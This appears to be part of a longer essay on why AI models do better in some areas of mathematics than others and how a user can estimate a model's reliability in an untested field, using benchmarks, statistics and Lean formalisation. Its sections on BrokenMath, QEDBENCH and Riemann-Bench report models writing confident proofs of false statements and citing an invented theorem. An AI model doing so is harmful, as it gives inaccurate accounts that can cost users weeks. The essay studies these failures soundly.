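| Try to prove the opposite and use what goes wrong | Needs judgement |
| Guess, find the fault, and guess again | Needs judgement |
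| Build the object in stages, meeting one condition at a time | Well suited |
| Choose an object at random | Well suited, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Show that almost every object works | Well suited |

By judgement he means a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which lets a mathematician abandon most routes early. This matters more in long arguments. Suppose every step of a proof offers ten options. There are then a million routes of six steps, and a fast enough computer can try them all. There are 10²⁰ routes of 20 steps, and a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten options at every step has only 2²⁰ of these 20-step routes left, or about a million.

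On this account, models do best on problems that a broad search can solve, and less well on those that need a deep search that only judgement keeps manageable. Models would then do better in some fields than in others because those fields have more problems of the first kind. A topologist whose problem needs a deep search would learn little from a test of shallow problems, whether in algebra or topology.

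Gowers's evidence is informal. He reports that experts were often amazed by a solution, then realised on a closer look that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it quite easily. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often got the reply that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. He stopped finding this encouraging after it had happened five times without progress.

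He also gave reasons why training on more text might not teach models judgement. Published proofs leave out dead ends, so they contain few examples of abandoning a bad idea. A system that can search so widely also has less need to learn to stop early. Even so, he expected models to overcome the difficulty, probably quite soon.

### What the counts of counterexamples show

Counterexamples are a minority of models' results in later counts, contrary to the claim that models mostly find counterexamples. Leech and colleagues report that 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

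The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that models are worse at counterexamples than people are. If there were 60 AI results, for example, the margin of error on the AI figure alone would be about 10 points. But the comparison does make it unlikely that models specialise strongly in counterexamples, at least among well-known problems.

The 21% is also a share of the successes, not a success rate. If 400 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model were false conjectures, the model found counterexamples to about 20% of those and made progress on 8% of the rest. If 1,200 were false, the figures would be 6.5% and 10.5%. Nobody knows which is closer, because most of the problems are still open. djbinder's comparison with human results is more informative, though people and models may have attempted different problems.

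Gowers wrote in August that the strongest theorems models had proved were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples. This part of his account is also now out of date, because OpenAI's partial result on the zeros of the zeta function and the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis have appeared since then. Both results are statements about every zero, and no counterexample that models had found by August was more famous.

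His explanation is consistent with these counts, because it concerns how models find proofs, not what kind of statement they prove. It applies as well to a general theorem that a model proved by trying many known techniques as it does to a counterexample. The zeta function result seems to fit this description in part. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but it also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes). OpenAI did not obtain the result by its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that this result needed far more computing than the others.

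The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction to two AI solutions shows how hard it is to decide such cases. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that apply it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart".

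Gowers would expect a system with wide knowledge to reuse a known trick. But Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and recognising that the trick applies in two such different places looks a lot like judgement, unless the model tried hundreds of other tricks first. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results. The case also counts against a simple version of the training-text explanation, since the model didn't need a large literature on the trick to use it.

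### Why the Erdős problems were an early success

The Erdős problems show how several of these causes can favour the same field. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says AI has succeeded on them mainly because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. That reason mostly restates the pattern, but the article's other reasons would apply in any field.

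Problems vary widely in difficulty, and the amount of variation affects how many a model solves. For example, two fields might each have 1,000 open problems whose average difficulty is 5 points above a model's ability. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points in one field and 1 point in the other, and the model solves everything below its own level, it will solve about 48 problems in the first field and none in the second. Someone who counted solutions would conclude that the model was much better at the first field, although its ability and the average difficulty are the same in both.

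Bloom's website also put the problems in one place and stated them clearly. Erdős had scattered them over more than 1,000 papers, sometimes in ambiguous wording. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the AI companies realised the list could serve as a benchmark.

Some of the early successes were searches of the literature. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that a model had solved Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported going through 700 problems marked as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine others. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that it was possible at first to laugh off the models' solutions for this reason. A well-read model has more chances to find existing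 solutions in a field with many obscure, half-forgotten problems than in a field with a few open problems that everyone knows.

In the unit distance problem, by contrast, a model's breadth of knowledge produced a new result. Erdős posed the problem, which concerns points in the plane, in 1946, and mathematicians generally believed his conjecture. OpenAI's model disproved it without geometric intuition, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

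Once models began solving Erdős problems, some people stopped working on them. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries. AI's share of new solutions in such a field will rise even if the models don't improve, because fewer people are working on the problems.

### How students differ from models

A student's success in advanced work is good evidence that they have the underlying basic skills. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematics professor Vatter argues that this inference fails for language models. He wrote after models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and he tested two versions of that year's GPT-5, the quick Instant and the slower Thinking.

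One of his problems for first-year students is to prove that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor greater than 1. Instant usually divided the numbers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2n + 1 left over. Two numbers from the same pair are consecutive, so they have no common factor greater than 1. But this division doesn't prove the claim, because the n + 1 chosen numbers could be one from each of the n pairs plus the leftover.

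Instant's proofs often omitted this case or included the false claim that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one (9 and 6 share 3). The correct ending is short. If no pair is complete, the choice must include 2n + 1 and either 1 or 2, and neither 1 nor 2 shares a factor with an odd number. Vatter tried dozens of times and never got a complete proof from Instant.

The same model gave a sound outline for finding the proportion of primes that have the form x² + 3y², a problem that takes years of coursework. The answer, one half, follows from theorems in algebraic number theory. Vatter can't imagine a student who knew that theory and also made the mistake about odd and even numbers. Students must master basic logic before reaching advanced material, but a model learns from elementary and advanced texts alike, and nothing guarantees that its advanced skills depend on the basic ones.

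The first-year problem and a correct solution had been online for more than a decade, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the failure. The Thinking model did solve it, usually in a couple of minutes. It wrote the same flawed proof, identified the gap, failed to repair it and started again with another approach. Vatter would expect a person to sense how close the first attempt was to a correct proof. A year later, Gowers described similar behaviour, in which persistence made up for a lack of judgement.

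Two problems and two models from 2025 are a small basis for a general claim, and the leading models of 2026 make far fewer mistakes on elementary problems. Vatter himself notes that the IMO results looked quite human. Both models solved the five easier problems and failed the hardest, as nearly all the best students did.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

If a model does worse in topology than in algebra on equally difficult problems, the cause could be less training text on topology, fewer checkable rewards, or less interest from its developer. These usually occur together, because a developer who cares about a field will add both text and rewards for it. Comparing released models therefore can't separate their effects, no matter how many models are compared.

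A developer could test how topology training affects a model's performance by training four copies of the model, each with a different amount of topology. Other mathematics would make up the difference, so that all four copies received the same total amount of training.

| | Few checkable topology problems | Many checkable topology problems |
|---|---|---|
| Little topology text | Starting point | Improves if rewards were lacking |
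| Much topology text | Improves if text was lacking | Improves most if each helps the other |

If the last copy gained much more than the other two combined, that would support Sun and colleagues' view that rewards work best on familiar material. Researchers could test whether spatial reasoning adds a separate difficulty by giving models the same problems with a figure, in words and in a formal language.

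To test Gowers's explanation, the researchers would also need problems from both algebra and topology that suit a broad search, and others from each field that need judgement. Specialists would have to sort the problems before any model tried them. Otherwise, they might classify a problem as needing judgement just because models failed at it, and no result could then disprove the explanation. If the explanation is right, the gap in performance between algebra and topology should almost disappear when the researchers compare problems of the same kind.

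Judgement is harder to test in strong models because an idea that looks like good judgement may come from a paper in the training data. Gowers suggests using weaker models with limited access to the mathematical literature. He also wonders what would happen if developers penalised a model during training for exploring too many dead ends. If that raised scores on problems that need judgement in both algebra and topology, without any new topology text in the training data, the way models search would explain their uneven performance better than the field of mathematics would.

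## What a test in one domain says about reliability in another

A topologist who has only a model's algebra score must decide how far to rely on the model in topology. That depends on how reliable it is there, meaning how often its answers are right and whether she would notice the wrong ones. Nobody has settled why models do better in some domains than in others, but she can estimate how well the algebra score predicts that reliability.

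### Predicting a topology score from an algebra score

Suppose that other models of similar strength have taken both an algebra test and a topology test, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.7. In topology they average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The topologist's model scored 1.5 standard deviations above average in algebra, so its predicted topology score is

70 + 0.7 × 1.5 × 10 = 80.5.

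The predicted topology score is 80.5%. This is lower than 85%, which would be 1.5 standard deviations above average, because part of a high algebra score comes from luck or from strengths that help only in algebra. The typical prediction error is 10 × √(1 − 0.7²), or 7.1 points, so the 95% range extends 14 points either way (1.96 × 7.1), from 66.5% to 94.5%. Without the algebra score, the best guess would have been 70%, with a range of about 50% to 90%.

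The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column gives the number of topology problems she would have to test the model on to narrow the range by the same amount.

| Correlation | Predicted score (%) | 95% range (%) | Equivalent number of topology problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.5 | 55.8 to 93.2 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 60.5 to 94.5 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 80.5 | 66.5 to 94.5 | 31 |
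| 0.9 | 83.5 | 75.0 to 92.0 | 73 |

These ranges assume that she knows the correlation, the average and the standard deviation exactly. If they come from only 20 models, the range for a correlation of 0.7 widens to about 64% to 97%. The correlation may also come from a more varied group of models than the ones she is considering, in which case it is too high for her purpose. And if nobody has tested any model in topology, she has no average to start from.

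Dekoninck and colleagues tested such predictions. They removed one model's score on one of their research-level benchmarks, predicted it from all the remaining results, and repeated this for 258 model-benchmark pairs. The predictions were off by 5.5 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within about 14 points either way, the same range as in the example. Predicting a score in an untested field is probably harder, because each of their benchmarks mixes many fields and the remaining results often included other monthly editions of the same test.

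### Testing the model on topology itself

If the topologist gives the model 50 topology problems and it solves 40, its score is 80% with a margin of error of about 11 points, or a range of 69% to 91%. That range is already narrower than the one from the algebra score, and she doesn't need results from any other model to calculate it.

She can also combine the prediction from the algebra score with the topology test result, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. A prediction of 80.5% and a test result of 80% give a range of about 72% to 89%, which is as narrow as the range from a test of about 80 problems. If the model solves only 30 of the 50 problems, the combined estimate is about 70%, halfway between the prediction and the result. The algebra score is still useful after a short test, but its influence shrinks as she adds topology problems.

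The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when a model answers every problem correctly, so a perfect result needs a different calculation. By the rule of three, a model that makes no errors on n problems could still have an error rate of up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

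With 50 problems and no errors, the limit is 6%. A model that is wrong 6% of the time has a 71% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 questions. To lower the limit to 1%, the topologist would need 300 problems without an error.

This assumes that the grading is right, that the problems don't all come from a few sources and, above all, that they resemble the problems she will bring to the model. Suppose the 50 problems come from textbooks, and 30% of her questions are of a kind not found in textbooks. A perfect score limits the error rate to 6% on the other 70% of her questions, but sets no limit on the rest. Her overall error rate could be as high as 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 34%.

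### Models that prove false theorems

An error rate also doesn't show what kinds of errors a model makes. A user loses a few minutes when the model responds that it is stuck, but can lose weeks to a convincing proof of a false theorem.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) built *BrokenMath*, a benchmark first released in October 2025, to measure how often models produce proofs of false statements. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 secondary-school competitions. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to write a false but plausible version. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then reworded these versions to make them more convincing and threw out any that were meaningless or obviously false. This left 501 problems, of which 318 originally asked for a proof and 183 for a final answer.

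In one original problem, a square has sides of 10 and a corner at (0, 0), and the points (3, 4) and (6, 2) lie inside it. The task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon whose vertices are the square's four corners and these two points, and whose sides don't cross. The largest area is 89 and the smallest is 45, so the difference is 44. In the false version, the task is to prove that the difference is 40.

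The team asked 11 models to prove the false statements. GPT-5-mini sorted the responses, and its labels matched human labels in 95% of a sample of 240. In the table, a model "proved" a false statement if it missed the flaw and presented a proof. The last two columns cover only the proof problems, split by whether the model could solve the original version.

| Model | Original problems solved (%) | False statements "proved" (%) | If it could solve the original (%) | If it couldn't (%) |
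|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.3 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.4 | 33.5 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.7 | 39.6 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| o4-mini | 44.1 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.6 | 55.5 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 56.1 | 47.1 | 61.3 |
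| Qwen3-235B | 37.9 | 64.9 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.7 | 70.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 |

Models that solved more problems generally accepted fewer false statements (correlation −0.68), but there were large exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost the same share of the original problems, yet DeepSeek offered proofs of nearly twice as many false statements.

The models solved far more problems in algebra than in the other three domains, where most of them did about equally well. But they accepted false statements much more often in geometry and combinatorics than in algebra and number theory. Someone who relies on the proofs can therefore face different risks in two domains where the models have similar accuracy, such as number theory and geometry.

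Petrov and colleagues suggest that a model can often test a claim in algebra or number theory by calculation, while geometry and combinatorics depend more on visual or creative reasoning. The open models' written reasoning in geometry is consistent with this. It often began with algebra that suggested the claim was false, then raised the possibility that a classical geometric argument could still prove it, and gave a flawed one.

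The wording of the request matters too. When the team told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check that a problem was correct before solving it, the share of false statements it "proved" fell by 34 percentage points. No prompt or training method they tried brought any model's rate to zero.

Models can also fail at more advanced algebra. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a university-level abstract algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. The grader noted that OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to show that the statement was false, but still asserted that it was true.

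### False claims and the models of 2026

The best models of late 2026 do much better. BrokenArXiv (Dekoninck et al.) applies the same idea to claims from research papers. Since August 2026, its false statements have been conjectures and predictions that a new paper refutes. GPT-6 Astra did not claim to prove the false statement in any of its 168 responses to the August edition. In 77 it called the statement false, and in 91 it reported failing to find a proof. It also presented all 13 of its wrong answers on the August edition of ArXivMath as guesses.

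A model can be accurate without being cautious about what it claims to prove. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on ArXivMath, slightly above the 79.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On BrokenArXiv, Opus scored 77.8% and Gemini 39.8%. A model that answered every request by saying it had no proof would have scored 66.7%.

A model's caution about claiming proofs is useful only if it still proves true statements. GPT-6.1 Sol was given 53 true statements and the corresponding false ones, with two attempts at each. It claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 attempts on the true statements (66%) and in 2 of 106 on the false ones (2%). At these rates, if half the statements a user tries are true, about 97% of the claimed proofs will be of true statements. If only a tenth are true, as may happen with speculative conjectures, the figure falls to about 80%. Some of the claimed proofs of true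 statements may also contain mistakes.

Both false proofs concerned the same statement and relied on a 1996 theorem that the new paper had refuted. A mathematician who trusted the literature could have made the same mistake. These results combine all fields, so they don't show whether geometry and combinatorics are still riskier than algebra.

Errors are more dangerous in fields the user doesn't know. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) describes a model that justified a wrong answer by citing a classification theorem that doesn't exist, with an invented reference. A specialist would probably wonder why she had never heard of the theorem. Someone who had seen the model do well in her own field and then used it in an unfamiliar one would be less likely to notice the error.

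### Domains missing from the test

A benchmark's name can suggest broader coverage than the benchmark has. Google DeepMind's Putnam-like dataset imitates the William Lowell Putnam competition for undergraduates, but it has no category for geometry or combinatorics. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the plan for each problem to have a version in Lean.

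The rest of the dataset is also uneven. Of its 96 problems, 57 are in analysis, 11 in linear algebra, 8 in probability, 6 each in number theory and polynomials, and 4 each in abstract algebra and discrete mathematics. Analysis therefore determines well over half of a model's total score. None of the problems is classified as geometry, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 8.7 out of 10 is not direct evidence of how well it does geometry, and only six of the problems behind that average test number theory.

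Even the scores by category need care, because the abstract algebra and linear algebra scores appear to be swapped for five of the six models. The paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.18 in abstract algebra and 9.25 in linear algebra. Experts graded each solution in whole points, so an average over the four abstract algebra problems must end in .00, .25, .50 or .75. An average of 8.18 is possible with 11 problems but not with four, and the overall average is correct only if the two scores are switched.

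### Problems that arrive as a description

Most benchmarks also leave out the first step in applying mathematics, which is to work out what the mathematical problem is. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on contest problems rewritten as practical situations. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and the harder problems in MATH-500.

The first kind of rewriting puts the same mathematics into a story, where three whole numbers, for example, become the settings of three components in an energy system. The second kind, which the team used only for the AIME problems, also hides some of the conditions. A problem may say that a set of indicator lights forms exactly 300 pairs instead of saying that there are 25 lights. The solver can recover the number with a short calculation, since 25 × 24/2 = 300.

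Open models lost an average of 13 points when the problems were rewritten as stories and 34 points when the stories had hidden conditions. Commercial models lost 13 and 20 points. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, solved 27 of the 30 original 2025 AIME problems (90.0%), 24 of the 30 stories (80.0%) and 20 of the 30 stories with hidden conditions (66.7%).

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors three models made on rewritten versions of problems they had solved. In about 80% of cases, the model had set up the wrong mathematical problem. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, failed to infer that a gear limited to six rotations per minute takes at least 10 seconds per rotation.

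Some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself, though. In one original AIME problem that the paper prints, three positive whole numbers can each be at most 3⁶, or 729. In the version with hidden conditions, three drones' step counts must each remain "below" a power of 3, which the solver can work out to be 729. Read literally, "below" excludes 729 and changes the answer. Three experts reviewed the rewritten problems, but a model that read this one literally would have been marked wrong.

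The results also predate the leading models of late 2026, whose accuracy may drop much less. Still, they show that a test score can be a poor guide to performance in practice even within a single domain. An engineer whose problem reduces to simple algebra may get a wrong answer from a model with an excellent algebra score. *How Far Are We?* (2026) found a related weakness in mathematical modelling contests, where models rarely chose an obviously wrong approach but often left out variables or constraints, or did not justify their equations.

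Training on such problems helps. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on ordinary problems, it solved 39.0% of the 2024 AIME stories. When they fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary problems and stories instead, it solved 52.5%.

### When a computer checks the proof

So far, the user has had to trust the model's answer. If the model writes a proof in Lean and the proof passes the check, its record in topology has no bearing on whether the proof is valid. A low success rate then costs time instead of causing errors. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and Lean rejects the failures. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake will do worse.)

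In 2026 this became practical for ordinary research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) links to instructions that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading model can follow to check their own papers.

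Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure will lead someone to check it again. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so some point x in the set has f(x) at least f(y) for every y in the set. A translator could reverse the order and write that for every y there is an x where f(x) is at least f(y). This is true of any function, since x can be y itself, so Lean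 would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with maxima.

Models often make this kind of mistake when translating. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two language models judged only 57.7% to be both well-formed and faithful. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the judges rejected some faithful translations.

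Translating a written proof into Lean can also hide its errors. *LeanSide* (2026) reports tests of a system that checks students' proofs, in which experts found that the system had mistranslated 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. A student might, for example, leave out a transpose and multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't accept such a product, so the system would keep revising its translation until it had repaired the student's mistake.

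A Lean proof can also take a different route from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds either way. But a reader who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't rely on Lean having checked it.

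In other cases, the Lean code covers only part of a paper. Of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem, according to Xena. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

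Reading the formal statement is much easier in some domains than in others. When Mathlib already has the definitions, the statement is often only a few lines long, and a mathematician who knows Lean can check it. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, in algebraic geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts. A topologist whose theorem uses unusual spaces may therefore need days to read the statement, even if she can trust the proof completely.

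### When a general score is enough

Testing a model in every domain is expensive and often unnecessary, because a general score is free and predicts performance in each domain correctly on average. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models between scores on ArXivMath and on the hardest part of FrontierMath, even though language models wrote the questions for the first and human experts wrote those for the second. The models probably varied a great deal in strength, which would raise the correlation, but the result is still relevant to someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

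As the contest results showed, a large lead in one domain predicts a lead in another better than a small one does. Suppose again that scores in two domains have a correlation of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 10 points each.

| Lead in the tested domain (points) | Chance that the same model is better in the other domain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 30 | 98% |

A separate test is unlikely to change a buyer's choice when one model's general score is 20 or 30 points higher than another's. But the leading models are usually only about 5 points apart, and choosing between them by general score is then only slightly better than choosing at random.

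A different task can also reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Opus 5.5 on every edition of ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv from August to October, but on the September edition of ArXivLean, Opus scored 47.2% and Sol 35.8%. The gap is six problems out of 53, so it could be partly luck. But Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus may have an advantage in formal proofs because it is better at programming.

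The general score is least useful for deciding whether to act on an answer without checking it, because even a model known to be the best available may be wrong too often. That decision depends more on the harm an error would do than on the model's ranking. A mathematician looking for ideas can use a model that is wrong half the time, but that error rate is too high for an engineer who puts the answer straight into a design.

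### A test plan

The size of the test depends on the error rate the topologist can accept. Ten problems are enough to catch a serious weakness, since a model that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting all ten right. Showing that the error rate is below 6% takes 50 correct answers and no errors. If she needs a much lower rate, checking every answer, in Lean or by hand, is probably better than writing hundreds of test problems.

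The problems should come from many of her own projects and be worded as she would normally word them. She needs to know the answers, but they shouldn't be online, where the model could have learned them, so recent unpublished lemmas are a good source. If she plans to describe a situation and let the model find the mathematics in it, the test problems should be written that way too.

Some of the statements should be false. *Euston* (2026) points out that a model that always answered "false" would get a perfect score on a test of only false statements, so each false statement should be paired with a true one. The person testing the model should ask for a proof as she would in practice, without hinting that the statement may be wrong.

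She should also run the model with the tools and settings she intends to use. When Dekoninck and colleagues raised the number of times models could use a programming tool from 20 to 200 per problem, the score of DeepSeek's V3.2 on one set of problems rose from 25% to 50%.

For each wrong answer, she should record whether the model expressed doubt and whether she would have caught the mistake without knowing the answer. If two models both get 80%, one that labels most of its errors as guesses is more useful than one that supports them with invented theorems. A colleague who doesn't know which statements are false could read the proofs first, to give a fairer estimate of how many errors would go unnoticed.

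The result applies only to the model a user tested. When the developer replaces that model, she can run the same problems again if she has kept them private. In the meantime, she can check a random sample of the answers she uses to see whether her questions still resemble those in the test.
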